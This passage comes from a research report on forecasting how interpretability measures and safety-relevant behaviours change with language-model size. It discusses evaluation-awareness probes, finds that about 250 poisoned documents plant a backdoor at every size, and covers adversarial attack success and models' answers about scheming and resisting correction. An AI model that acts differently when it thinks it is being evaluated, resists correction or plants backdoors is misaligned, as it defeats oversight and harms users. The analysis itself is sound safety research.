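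The best layer also moved, from 96–97% of the way up the network in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models to only 2–3% in the 14B and 32B models. A team that kept its probe at the same relative depth in the larger model would have probed the wrong part of the network. For Wu and Wei's last-token truth probe, however, the best layer was 64–80% of the way up in all seven Qwen2.5 models, so keeping the same relative depth would have worked fairly well.

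The two studies used the same Qwen2.5 sizes but got very different patterns, perhaps partly because they trained their probes differently. Wu and Wei trained each probe on up to a million examples of the task they tested it on. Manek used 203 synthetic pairs and tested the resulting direction on another dataset, so the score also depends on how well the direction transfers. A small change in the direction could change the score a lot even if what the model represents changes little.

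Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found that probe accuracy rose steeply with model size when prompts contained an explicit cue, such as a statement that the answer would be scored or that a friend was asking casually. Accuracy was 71% on the 0.6B Qwen3 model, 86% at 14B, and 100% at both 30B and 235B. A power law fitted to the two smallest models predicts an error rate of about 12% at 30B, and assuming no change gives 14%, but the actual rate was zero. From 30B to 235B, assuming no change is exactly right, because accuracy can't rise any further. Size alone was not sufficient for high accuracy, since Llama-4-Scout, with 109 billion total parameters, scored only 71%.

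Researchers also dispute what these probes detect. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of ordinary use. The probe classified 94.5% of ordinary messages as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. Training on data that included both purposes in each format cut this to 7.2%. The experiment covers one model and uses a different training set from Chaudhary and colleagues', so it does not directly refute their law, but a trend in the standard probe's results may be a trend in how strongly models represent format.

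In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they asked the models themselves to classify the prompts. Gemma 2 9B-Instruct scored an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, but 0.508 once the format no longer revealed the answer. Across 37 models, a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to AUROC, while instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. These results come from the models' answers rather than from probes, but they are another reason to keep the training stage fixed when fitting a trend across sizes.

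Using the best layer's score also makes the measure less stable. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), the probe's AUROC on Gemma 3-4B went from 0.44 in layer 12 to 0.75 in layer 13 and back to 0.44 in layer 14. The model's headline score therefore depends on a single layer whose neighbours are slightly worse than guessing. If the balance between format and context also shifts with size, as the title states, the same score can reflect different things in a small model and a large one. To forecast evaluation awareness, a researcher would first need to separate format from purpose in the training data, then measure several sizes of one model family.

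## Do features, geometry and circuits change predictably with size?

Most studies of features, geometry and circuits describe a pattern across model sizes without testing a forecast on a held-out model. An exception is a study by Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to use named concepts.

### Forecasts for a model built from named concepts

An ordinary transformer turns its final list of activations straight into scores for the possible output tokens. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put a concept module between the two. It splits the final activations h into three parts:

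h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the directions of about 33,700 named concepts, u is the same sum for about 101,000 further concepts that the model learns during training, and ε is the remainder. Steerling-8B is the largest model with this design.

Four measures describe how well the split works. Concept loss is the error in the module's guesses about which named concepts a passage contains. Independence loss measures the overlap between k and u, and is zero if the two don't vary together. Concept contribution is the share of the output scores that comes from concepts:

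contribution = (|k's part| + |u's part|) / (|k's part| + |u's part| + |ε's part|)

To measure known concept alignment, another language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matches the tokens that the concept promotes most.

Madsen and colleagues trained small models on four computing budgets and fitted each measure m to the computing power C:

m(C) = e ± A · C^(−β)

The measure approaches the limit e as C grows. The sign is plus for measures that fall towards the limit and minus for those that rise. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 246 times the largest of the small budgets.

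They did not compare these forecasts with assuming no change. They present the small models' scores as charts, so the no-change forecast has to be estimated from the fitted curves. For concept contribution, the limit is 1, the exponent β is 0.134 and the forecast for Steerling-8B is 0.915, which is 0.085 below the limit. The largest small-model budget has 246 times less computing power, which makes the gap 246^0.134 = 2.09 times as wide, or 0.178. The estimated no-change forecast is therefore 0.822.

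| Measure | Better if | Trend forecast | No change (estimated) | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 to 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 7.1 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.82 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.6 | 3.77 |

On these estimates, the trend forecast's error was lower than the no-change forecast's by 89% for independence loss, about 50% for alignment and 28% for contribution. Concept loss hardly changes with computing power, and both forecasts came within about 0.0004 of the result. But the small models' scores were widely scattered around the curves, so a no-change forecast based on one small model's actual score could have been better or worse than one based on the curve.

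The same small models also gave forecasts of Steerling-8B's ordinary loss, which was 2.72. A power law without a floor predicted about 2.25, and a formula with a floor predicted 2.61. The no-change forecast is about 3.3, which is the power law's value at the largest budget used for the small models. Both trends were therefore more accurate than assuming no change, and adding a parameter for the floor improved the forecast.

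A more detailed formula was less successful at forecasting the interpretability measures. Madsen and colleagues fitted the measures to parameters and training tokens separately, using five constants instead of three. The new formula explained 88% to 94% of the variance among the small models of Steerling's type, up from 50% to 75%. But its prediction of 0.62 for independence loss missed by 0.92, compared with 0.61 for the simpler formula, and its prediction of 3.97 for alignment missed by 0.19, compared with 0.10. Only its forecast for contribution was slightly better.

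### What the Guide Labs test leaves open

The training recipe changed between the small models and the large one. During the last third of Steerling-8B's pretraining, the independence loss rose sharply, peaking at around 2.7. To correct this, Madsen and colleagues trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with a new penalty for overlap, a different schedule for hiding tokens and other changes. The figure of 1.55 was measured after this extra training. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) correctly describes that result as better than predicted, but a forecast from the small models could not account for the new penalty because they were trained without it.

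| Measure | After pretraining | After the extra 150 billion tokens | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Whether the trend or the no-change forecast is more accurate can depend on the training stage. For concept contribution, the trend forecast missed the pretrained model's score by 0.064, while the estimated no-change forecast missed it by 0.03. After instruction tuning, the trend forecast was clearly more accurate, missing by 0.022 compared with about 0.07 for no change. The instruction-tuned model's independence loss was 0.70 worse than the trend forecast, but the no-change forecast would have missed by much more.

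The test also involves a larger increase in training data than in model size. By the study's compute formula, a 1.5B model trained with the largest budget used for the small models would see about 25 billion tokens. Steerling-8B is roughly five times as large but saw 54 times as much text. In the small models, concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with the number of parameters, while alignment improved mainly with the number of tokens. Alignment might therefore change much less than these forecasts suggest in a model family like Pythia, where every model sees the same text.

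The list of concepts is the same length at every model size, so the concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters and about 4% of Steerling-8B's. Madsen and colleagues say this makes the smallest models' losses artificially high and the fitted slope too steep. It could affect the interpretability measures in the same way.

Even a cleaner test would be weak evidence about ordinary language models. Training directly minimises concept loss and independence loss, so forecasting them is much like forecasting training loss, which extrapolating trends already does well. A third training term pushes contribution upwards, and deleting ε would set it to 1 at any size. Only alignment is not a direct target of training, and the trend's advantage there was about 0.1 on a five-point scale. Guide Labs was also evaluating its own product, and other groups have not repeated the test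 on their own models.

### Neurons in ordinary models

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron is a single unit in one of the model's layers, with one activation per token. Nobody designs these neurons to match concepts. Some respond to one recognisable thing, such as a programming language, but most respond to a mixture of things.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted neurons that recur in separately trained models. They ran two models of similar size on the same set of about 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. They called two neurons Rosetta Neurons if each was the other's best match. They did this with Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models from about 100M to 30B parameters.

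The number of matches R followed a power law in the number of neurons x:

R = c · x^α

The exponent α was about 0.5 to 0.7 for every combination of families, and the range was the same for vision models. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no trend with size, so the matching method alone does not explain the growth.

An exponent below 1 means that the number of shared neurons grows but their share of all neurons shrinks. Dravid and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited space. Suppose that the r-th most important feature is worth r^(−b) to the model, with b greater than 1, and that s_r measures how cleanly a single neuron captures it. With N neurons, the model maximises

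Σ r^(−b) · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm makes each further gain in cleanness worth less than the last, so it pays to spread the budget over several features. The best solution captures features up to a cutoff rank and leaves the rest mixed together. The cutoff grows as N^(1/b), more slowly than N. The measured exponents correspond to b between about 1.4 and 2.

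The same calculation implies that features already inside the cutoff become cleaner as the model grows. To check this in Pythia, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron favours a few output tokens over all others. This selectivity rose with size among the shared neurons and stayed near zero among the rest. Larger models' shared neurons also responded more often to code and mathematics. One shared neuron from Pythia-6.9B scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect, at picking JavaScript functions out of a mixed collection. An unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

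The number of shared neurons is a good candidate for a trend forecast because it grows with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the total multiplies the number of shared neurons by 1.52. Assuming a constant count would then give a forecast that is 34% too low, and assuming a constant share would give one that is 32% too high. The power law explains about 99% of the variance in the counts, but that figure describes models used in the fit. Dravid and colleagues' main results do not include a forecast tested on a held-out model. The forecast would also have to cover two future models, because a neuron counts as shared only if another model has a match for it.

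In an earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked people to work out what individual units in nine vision networks responded to. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. The networks differed in design as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. This result may also be compatible with that of Dravid and colleagues. In their vision models, the proportion of neurons that responded to a single visual feature rose with size among shared neurons and fell among the others. Because shared neurons are a small and shrinking minority, the average over all neurons could stay flat while both groups change. Assuming no change would then forecast the average well, but not either group.

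### Larger autoencoders are not larger models

Researchers have also found power laws for sparse autoencoders, but usually by keeping the language model fixed and making the autoencoder larger, as Madsen and colleagues point out. For example, a curve fitted to Templeton and colleagues' three autoencoders could forecast what an autoencoder with 100 million features would recover from Claude 3 Sonnet, but not what any autoencoder would recover from a larger model.

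Reconstruction error depends on both the number of features in the dictionary, F, and the size of the model, N. To forecast the error for a larger model, a researcher needs measurements at several values of N and must decide whether to keep F fixed or increase it with N. Suppose every Pythia model gets a dictionary of 32,768 features. That is 64 features per activation dimension in the 70M model, but only 6.4 in the 12B model. If the error is higher for the 12B model, the cause could be the model itself or its relatively smaller dictionary. Keeping the ratio at 64 would require about 328,000 features for the 12B model, and the trend might look quite different.

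This is the same difficulty as choosing between a count and a share, and it affects both forecasts. A prediction of "no change in reconstruction error" is incomplete until the researcher says which dictionary the larger model will get.

### Geometry

The evidence on geometry is less regular. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) compared seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, and three models from other families. It tests whether the distances between activations in a layer line up more with the directions the model uses to choose its next token than with random directions.

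Distances in the intermediate layers did line up in this way, but in the later layers the alignment depended on model size. In models with activation lists of up to 1,024 entries, late layers gradually lost the alignment during training, even while the loss kept improving. Models with 2,048 entries or more kept it throughout. In Pythia, the change comes between the 410M and 1B models. Assuming no change from the three smallest models would have given the wrong answer for the 1B model, and fitting a smooth curve to those three would probably have failed too. From the 1B model upwards, assuming no change would have given the right answer at every size.

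The 1B model has twice the width of the 410M model but fewer layers, so Pythia alone can't show whether width, depth or total size causes the break. Xu attributes it to limited capacity in narrow models, where a few dominant directions drift away from those used for prediction and mask the underlying structure. When Xu removed the dominant directions, the alignment returned.

The claim should be treated as provisional, because Xu rewrote and retitled the paper in November. The new version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), no longer claims a break with size in its main text. It also warns that distances between activations, which the May analysis relied on, can miss differences that change a model's predictions.

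The November version instead reports a pattern that holds at every size tested. The unembedding, the table that converts a model's final activations into scores for each token, amplifies some directions much more than others. Xu changed the activations along the 5% of directions that it amplifies least. In all ten models, from 70M to about 8B parameters, this altered the predictions several times as much, on average, as random changes of the same length. It is sensible to forecast that the next model will show this effect too. But the ten models come from three families, so they don't form a single series for fitting a trend in the effect's strength.

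*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Size alone predicted this resemblance poorly. The overall effect of size was small, but its direction differed between subjects. Among models specialised in mathematics, the 7B model was less tree-like than its smaller relative in every subject tested, most of all on programming problems. The middle layers had nearly the same value at every size, and most of the difference was in the first few layers and the last ones. Assuming no change might therefore work well for a middle layer but badly for the final layer of the same model.

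Training time complicates comparisons between model sizes. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found the same sequence of three geometric phases in OLMo models from 1B to 7B and Pythia models from 160M to 12B. Assuming no change with size is therefore also a good forecast for the order of the phases. But the measures of geometry switch between rising and falling across the phases, so if a small model and a large one are in different phases, a difference caused by the amount of training could look like a trend with size.

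### The same circuit method in larger models

A researcher might forecast at least two properties of a circuit, the method it uses and the number of components it has. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied both in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using four simple tasks and Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters.

In the task they analysed most closely, a model should complete "John and Mary went to a store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It does this using attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. One group of heads detects that John's name has appeared twice. A second group uses this to steer later heads away from John. The last group copies the remaining name into the output, with help from heads that lower the score of the repeated name.

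To test whether a model relied on one of these steps, Tigges and colleagues disrupted the heads responsible and measured the damage to the model's answer. They divided this by the damage from disrupting every component that could feed into the same step. In models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer.

A researcher who had worked out the method in the 160M model and assumed no change would have been largely right about a model 17 times as large. They would have missed only the heads that specialise in detecting duplicate words, which the larger models used and the 160M model did not. Starting from the 70M model would not have worked, because it never learned the task.

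Assuming no change also predicted how quickly models learned this task better than extrapolating a trend did. The 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the same pace as the 160M model, while the models from 410M to 2.8B learned it faster. A trend based on the models up to 2.8B might therefore have wrongly predicted that the 6.9B and 12B models would also learn it faster. The heads that copy names appeared at similar points in training at every size studied, after about 2 to 8 billion tokens.

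Some components develop earlier in training in larger models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token across several training runs of Pythia models with 14M to 410M parameters. These heads developed along similar paths in all the models, but in larger ones they appeared earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak. Their positions in the network were less consistent.

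The position of a given type of attention head is hard to forecast even within one model. Tigges and colleagues found that a head in layer 4 of the 160M model stopped copying names after about 30 billion training tokens, while other heads took over and performance held steady. It is therefore much safer to forecast that a larger model will have the same type of head than to forecast where that head will be.

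### The size of a circuit

A forecast that the number of components in a circuit stays the same should eventually fail as models grow. For each task and model, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance. On all four tasks, larger models tended to have circuits with more components. Larger models also have more components in total, about 1,060 in the 2.8B model compared with 156 in the 160M model, so the number in the circuit can rise even while their share of the total falls.

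If we assume six evenly spaced models, a straight-line trend and independent noise, we can use the break-even calculation to estimate roughly whether a fitted line would forecast these sizes better than assuming no change. Under these assumptions, each correlation implies a ratio between b, the average step from one model to the next, and σ, the scatter around the line.

| Task | Correlation with model size | Implied step |
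|---|---|---|
| Completing a date range with a later year | 0.90 | 0.99σ |
| Naming the person who received something | 0.72 | 0.50σ |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 0.72 | 0.50σ |
| Choosing a pronoun to match a name | 0.60 | 0.36σ |

With three models measured, a fitted line forecasts the next model better than assuming no change only if the step is larger than 1.15σ, and all four steps are smaller than that. With four models, the line would be better only for date ranges. With five, it would be better for all four tasks, though barely for pronouns. Assuming no change therefore describes the growth of circuits poorly, but it can still give the better forecast for the next model when few have been measured.

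Even the direction of the trend is uncertain for some tasks. With six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.81 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and only the date-range task meets that threshold. Tigges and colleagues also averaged circuit sizes over all of training, including circuits from before a model could do the task. They found that circuit size sometimes fluctuated considerably during training, with no clear pattern, so a measurement from one finished model could be noisier than these averages.

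Researchers can reduce noise from the extraction procedure by extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that most runs select, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. This should give a steadier quantity to track across model sizes. In every model above 70M parameters, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. In the team's copying task, circuits extracted with rare words were consistently larger than those extracted with common ones, so using rarer words for larger models could create an apparent growth trend.

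The scoring method must also stay the same across model sizes. Some researchers test a circuit by keeping only the connections that the extraction method selected, while others keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second approach raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If circuit size is defined as the fewest connections needed to reach 80% of the model's performance, switching between the two approaches could change the measured size far more than moving to the next larger model does.

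The case for assuming that larger models use the same method as smaller ones is strongest for tasks like these, which Tigges and colleagues chose because small models can do them. They expect that harder tasks may allow more varied methods, and they took all their circuits from Pythia models. A larger model could also replace a simple method with a better one that smaller models don't have the capacity for. To test this, researchers would need to predict the circuit for a harder task from several small models, then compare the prediction with the circuit they extract from a larger one.

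## Do safety-relevant behaviours follow trends across sizes?

Some behaviours change steadily with model size, some barely change, and others go up and down. Most studies of these behaviours fitted a curve to all their models, so they did not test a forecast. But several published their values, so a reader can leave out the largest model and check whether the trend in the smaller ones or an assumption of no change would have predicted it better.

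### Copying from the context

Language models often rely on text that a user or search tool has put in the prompt, and some of it is false or irrelevant. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such text pushes a model towards a wrong answer. They gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is", and recorded its logit (the raw score that it converts into a probability) for a wrong answer. They then put a short text containing the wrong answer before the sentence and recorded the logit again.

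This increase in the wrong word's logit is called contextual entrainment. An increase of 2 makes the wrong word about 7 times as likely relative to a word whose logit did not change, and an increase of 5 makes it about 150 times as likely. Across six Pythia models from 410M to 12B, the increase followed a power law in model size, growing with size for some types of added text and shrinking for others.

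| Added text | Example | Exponent (Pythia) | Change per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −0.258 | −16% |
| Related true statement | The capital of France is Paris. | −0.089 | −6% |
| Irrelevant true statement | Dolphins are mammals. | +0.078 | +6% |
| Random word | Telescope. | +0.156 | +11% |

Larger models were therefore less affected by false statements but more likely to copy words unrelated to the question. Both trends also appeared in Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven models from 111M to 13B parameters.

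Kukreja and colleagues fitted these laws to all the models. The forecasts in the next table were calculated for this report by holding out the largest model of each family and fitting a power law to the rest.

| Held-out model and added text | No change | Power law | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, false | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| Pythia-12B, related | 3.40 | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Pythia-12B, irrelevant | 2.69 | 2.89 | 2.72 |
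| Pythia-12B, random | 2.36 | 2.59 | 2.78 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B, false | 2.77 | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B, related | 4.27 | 3.84 | 3.90 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B, irrelevant | 4.50 | 5.14 | 4.61 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B, random | 1.93 | 2.25 | 1.97 |

The power-law forecast and the no-change forecast are each closer four times, and both miss by 0.25 on average. Taking the midpoint of the two cuts the average miss to 0.17. This is disappointing given how well the power laws fit the full data, but the last step up in size is less than twofold in both families, so the trend would produce only a small change. The scatter can't come from too few prompts, since there were more than a million for each kind of text, so it must come mostly from differences between the individual models.

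The trend predicts much better than no change over a longer distance. When fitted only to the models up to 1.4B (Pythia) or 1.3B (Cerebras-GPT), the power law is closer than no change in seven of the eight cases, again by the author's own calculation. Its average miss at 12B or 13B is 0.32, compared with 1.01 for no change. Wu and Wei's safety probes showed the same pattern, with the trend having a modest advantage one model size ahead and a large one further ahead.

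A forecaster might care more about the gap between the wrong answer's increase and the right answer's, because it helps determine which word the model produces. With false statements on Cerebras-GPT, the gap shrank from 6.50 in the smallest model to 1.11 at 1.3B, then stayed between 1.07 and 1.67 in the three larger models. For the 13B model, a power law fitted to the six smaller models forecasts a gap of 0.75, and assuming no change gives 1.23. The measured gap was 1.07, so assuming no change was more accurate (author's own calculation). Which method forecasts better can therefore depend on which number the researcher tracks, even within the same experiment.

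### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular phrase appears in the prompt. An attacker can create one by planting documents in the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents this takes as models grow. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

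The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents and did not work with 100. As far as the experiment could detect, no forecast would have been better than assuming the same count at every size, but assuming the same share of the training data would have failed badly. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600M model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13B model's. Applying the 600M model's share to the 13B model would have given a forecast of about 5,400 documents (author's own calculation).

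The number of documents needed may not be exactly the same at every size. Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the number needed lies between 100 and 250 at each size, and it could have risen or fallen by a factor of up to 2.5 without their noticing. By the author's calculation, that allows a power law in the amount of training data with an exponent anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. If the number needed were a constant share of the training data, the exponent would be 1, which the results clearly rule out.

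Model size and data size grew together in the main experiment, but Souly and colleagues also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor worked about equally well, so the amount of clean data made little difference at a fixed model size.

The comparison across sizes covers only one fairly harmless backdoor, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. But they planted it during fine-tuning, mainly in a single 8B model. The number needed for that kind of backdoor could plausibly stay constant in much larger models, but this is untested.

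### Resistance to attacks

The evidence on robustness is much less regular. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models on four tasks, such as recognising spam, but did not train them to resist attacks. They then added a few meaningless words to each text to make the models classify it wrongly. The attack success rate is the share of correct answers that become wrong. Larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak. On film reviews, the typical success rate rose at two of the increases in model size. On spam, robustness hardly changed between 100M and 1B parameters.

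Random differences were large. Changing the random seed, or starting from a slightly earlier checkpoint of the same model, could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than making it ten times larger. The break-even calculation gives an idea of what this does to forecasts. The ten Pythia models from 14M to 12B grow by a factor of 2.1 per step on average. If the scatter is as large as the effect of a doubling, each step is about 1.1σ, and a fitted line needs four models to beat no change. If the scatter is as large as the effect of a tenfold increase, each step is only 0.33σ, and even five models are barely enough. (Both figures are the author's own calculation, and they treat differences that can occur as if they were typical.)

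Averaging over several fine-tuning seeds can't remove the part of this noise that comes from pretraining, because each of these Pythia models was pretrained only once.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) give the full results in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. In 2025 they added Qwen2.5 models, two more classification tasks and one task in which the model writes an answer. The trend in models without safety training was no steadier in the larger study. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7B parameters than against one with 124M. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on two tasks, but not on spam, and not clearly on the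 fourth.

No single forecasting method would have worked for all of these. For film reviews, extrapolating a trend would have beaten assuming no change across a large gap in model size, though it would have got the direction of some single steps wrong. For spam, assuming no change from the 124M model would have been more accurate at 6.7B. Models below 100M were markedly less robust, so a trend line through them would have predicted further improvement. These comparisons are this report's own reading of the published results, since Howe and colleagues present most of the success rates as charts.

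The trend was more regular in models with safety training. When attackers tried to make Qwen2.5-Instruct models answer harmful requests, the success rate fell with each increase in size from 0.5B to 14B. Howe and colleagues think safety training explains this, because larger models needed fewer examples of an attack to learn to withstand it. In their 2024 report, they also found that larger models almost always did better after training against attacks, but they found no simple formula linking size to success rate. A forecaster would therefore have a good idea of the trend's direction but not its exact shape.

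Computing power spent on an attack was a better basis for extrapolating its success rate than model size. Success rates rose smoothly with this computing power, both before and after defensive training. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained at every model size studied, though by less in larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could have the advantage in large enough models if the attacker's gain keeps shrinking with size. But this forecast extends well beyond the models they tested, so a safety plan should not depend on it.

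### Answers to questions about risky behaviour

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied how pretraining alone affects a model's answers about itself. They trained 85 models on each of three text collections, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations per model. They then used questions published by Anthropic to measure the average probability that the models gave to answers in line with various risky behaviours.

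Answers that favoured self-improvement, gaining influence or self-replication became more likely with more computing power. Answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction did not.

| Change per tenfold increase in computing power (percentage points) | First collection | Second collection | Third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Resisting correction | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.39 |

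If these slopes continued, a no-change forecast for a model with ten times the computing power would be off by at most 0.4 percentage points. An error that small would not matter for most purposes, so there would be little reason to fit a trend to either behaviour. For the three behaviours that rise, a trend is better in principle, at least when forecasting much larger models.

This evidence is a weak basis for forecasting deployed models. Choosing an answer to a question about scheming is very different from scheming, and none of these models had gone through the later training that shapes an assistant's behaviour. Even the largest had only about a billion parameters, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter.

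### Memorised text, in total and item by item

Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which is a privacy problem if a passage contains personal details. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* whether a small model can be used to predict which passages a larger one will memorise. They gave a Pythia model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly.

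Each smaller model's memorised sequences served as a forecast for the 12B model. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorised sequences that the 12B model also memorised. Recall is the share of the 12B model's memorised sequences that the smaller model also memorised. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of sequences the smaller model memorised as a share of the number the 12B model memorised, because the number they have in common cancels out.

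| Model | Precision | Recall | Total relative to 12B (author's own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 21% |
| 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 30% |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 43% |
| 1B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 55% |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 60% |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 72% |
| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 90% |

The total grows smoothly enough to forecast. With parameters counted without embeddings, a power law fitted to the five models up to 1.4B gives a total for the 12B model that is 8% too high, while no change from the 1.4B model is 40% too low. One rung ahead, the power law is 6% too high and no change is 10% too low. The choice of parameter count matters here. With the sizes in the models' names, the power law's one-rung forecast is 15% too high, and no change becomes the better method. (These are also the author's own calculations.)

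Forecasts for individual sequences are much worse. Here, a no-change forecast assumes that the larger model will memorise exactly the sequences that the smaller one did. Using the 1.4B model's list this way misses 45% of the sequences that the 12B model memorised. Precision is high because larger models memorise nearly everything that smaller ones do, but they also memorise a great deal more, so a larger model may well memorise a sequence that is missing from the smaller model's list. For a developer who wants to be sure that the larger model will not reproduce a particular phone number, missing a memorised sequence is a more serious error than wrongly predicting one.

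Checking the large model partway through training gave limited help in predicting what it would finally memorise. After about 16% of training, the 12B model's recall was only 0.50, lower than when the fully trained 6.9B model was used as the predictor. Recall passed 0.9 only after about 86% of training.

A more recent method does better by learning what makes a sequence easy to memorise. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B on the same data and recorded which sequences each memorised as a result. The memorisation rate grew as a power law in model size, with exponents from 0.39 to 0.83. With those exponents, the 14B model memorises 4 to 16 times as much as the 0.5B model, so assuming no change from the smallest model to the largest would give a very poor forecast. The 14B model also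 memorised 93% to 95% of the sequences that the 0.5B model did, but these would make up only about 6% to 26% of everything the 14B model memorised (author's own calculation).

Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier on that list instead of copying it. The classifier's inputs describe each sequence before fine-tuning, including how compressible the text is, how well the model already predicts it, and how much one training step improves that prediction. They then took the same measurements on the 14B model and applied the classifier trained on the 0.5B model's results. It separated memorised sequences from others with an AUROC of 0.965 on web text, 0.909 on computer code and 0.734 on chat conversations.

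Such forecasts can be useful. On the 1.5B model, removing the 10% of code sequences that the classifier rated most at risk cut the memorisation rate from 3.72% to 1.87%, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it. But this problem is easier than the one Biderman and colleagues studied, where the large model has not yet been pretrained and so can't be measured. Here the pretrained 14B model can be measured, and only the effect of fine-tuning it has to be forecast.

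### Small models as stand-ins for choosing data

Developers also use small models to choose training data for a large one, for example to predict whether adding a source of text would make it more toxic. This requires a different kind of no-change forecast, that the data that are better for a small model are also better for a large one.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained a 57M model and a 760M model on each of ten datasets. The larger models used 175 times as much computing power. For each of six tests, they plotted the large models' losses against the small models' and fitted a line to the ten points. R², the share of variation the line explains, was 0.99 on the web-text collection C4 and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. It was 0.97 on two other tests, 0.89 on a mixed text collection and 0.65 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension.

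With an R² of 0.99, the scatter is about a tenth as large as the differences between datasets, so a small model's results are good enough to choose between most of them. With an R² of 0.65, the scatter is about 60% as large, and the small model's results could easily lead to the wrong choice. Models with 40M parameters, trained with 1/370 of the computing power used for the large ones, were unreliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

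Small models could be informative even on tasks where they did no better than guessing. On HellaSwag, their accuracy was at chance, but their losses still closely followed the large models' losses across datasets. This supports Bhagia and colleagues' use of loss as an intermediate measure when accuracy is flat.

As with memorisation, individual items were harder to forecast than averages. The small and large models' losses agreed on the great majority of individual HellaSwag questions but far fewer SQuAD questions. Khaddaj and colleagues measured only losses and accuracy in language models, so their results don't show whether small models would also predict which data make a large model more toxic or less honest.

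### Rare behaviours and the number of queries

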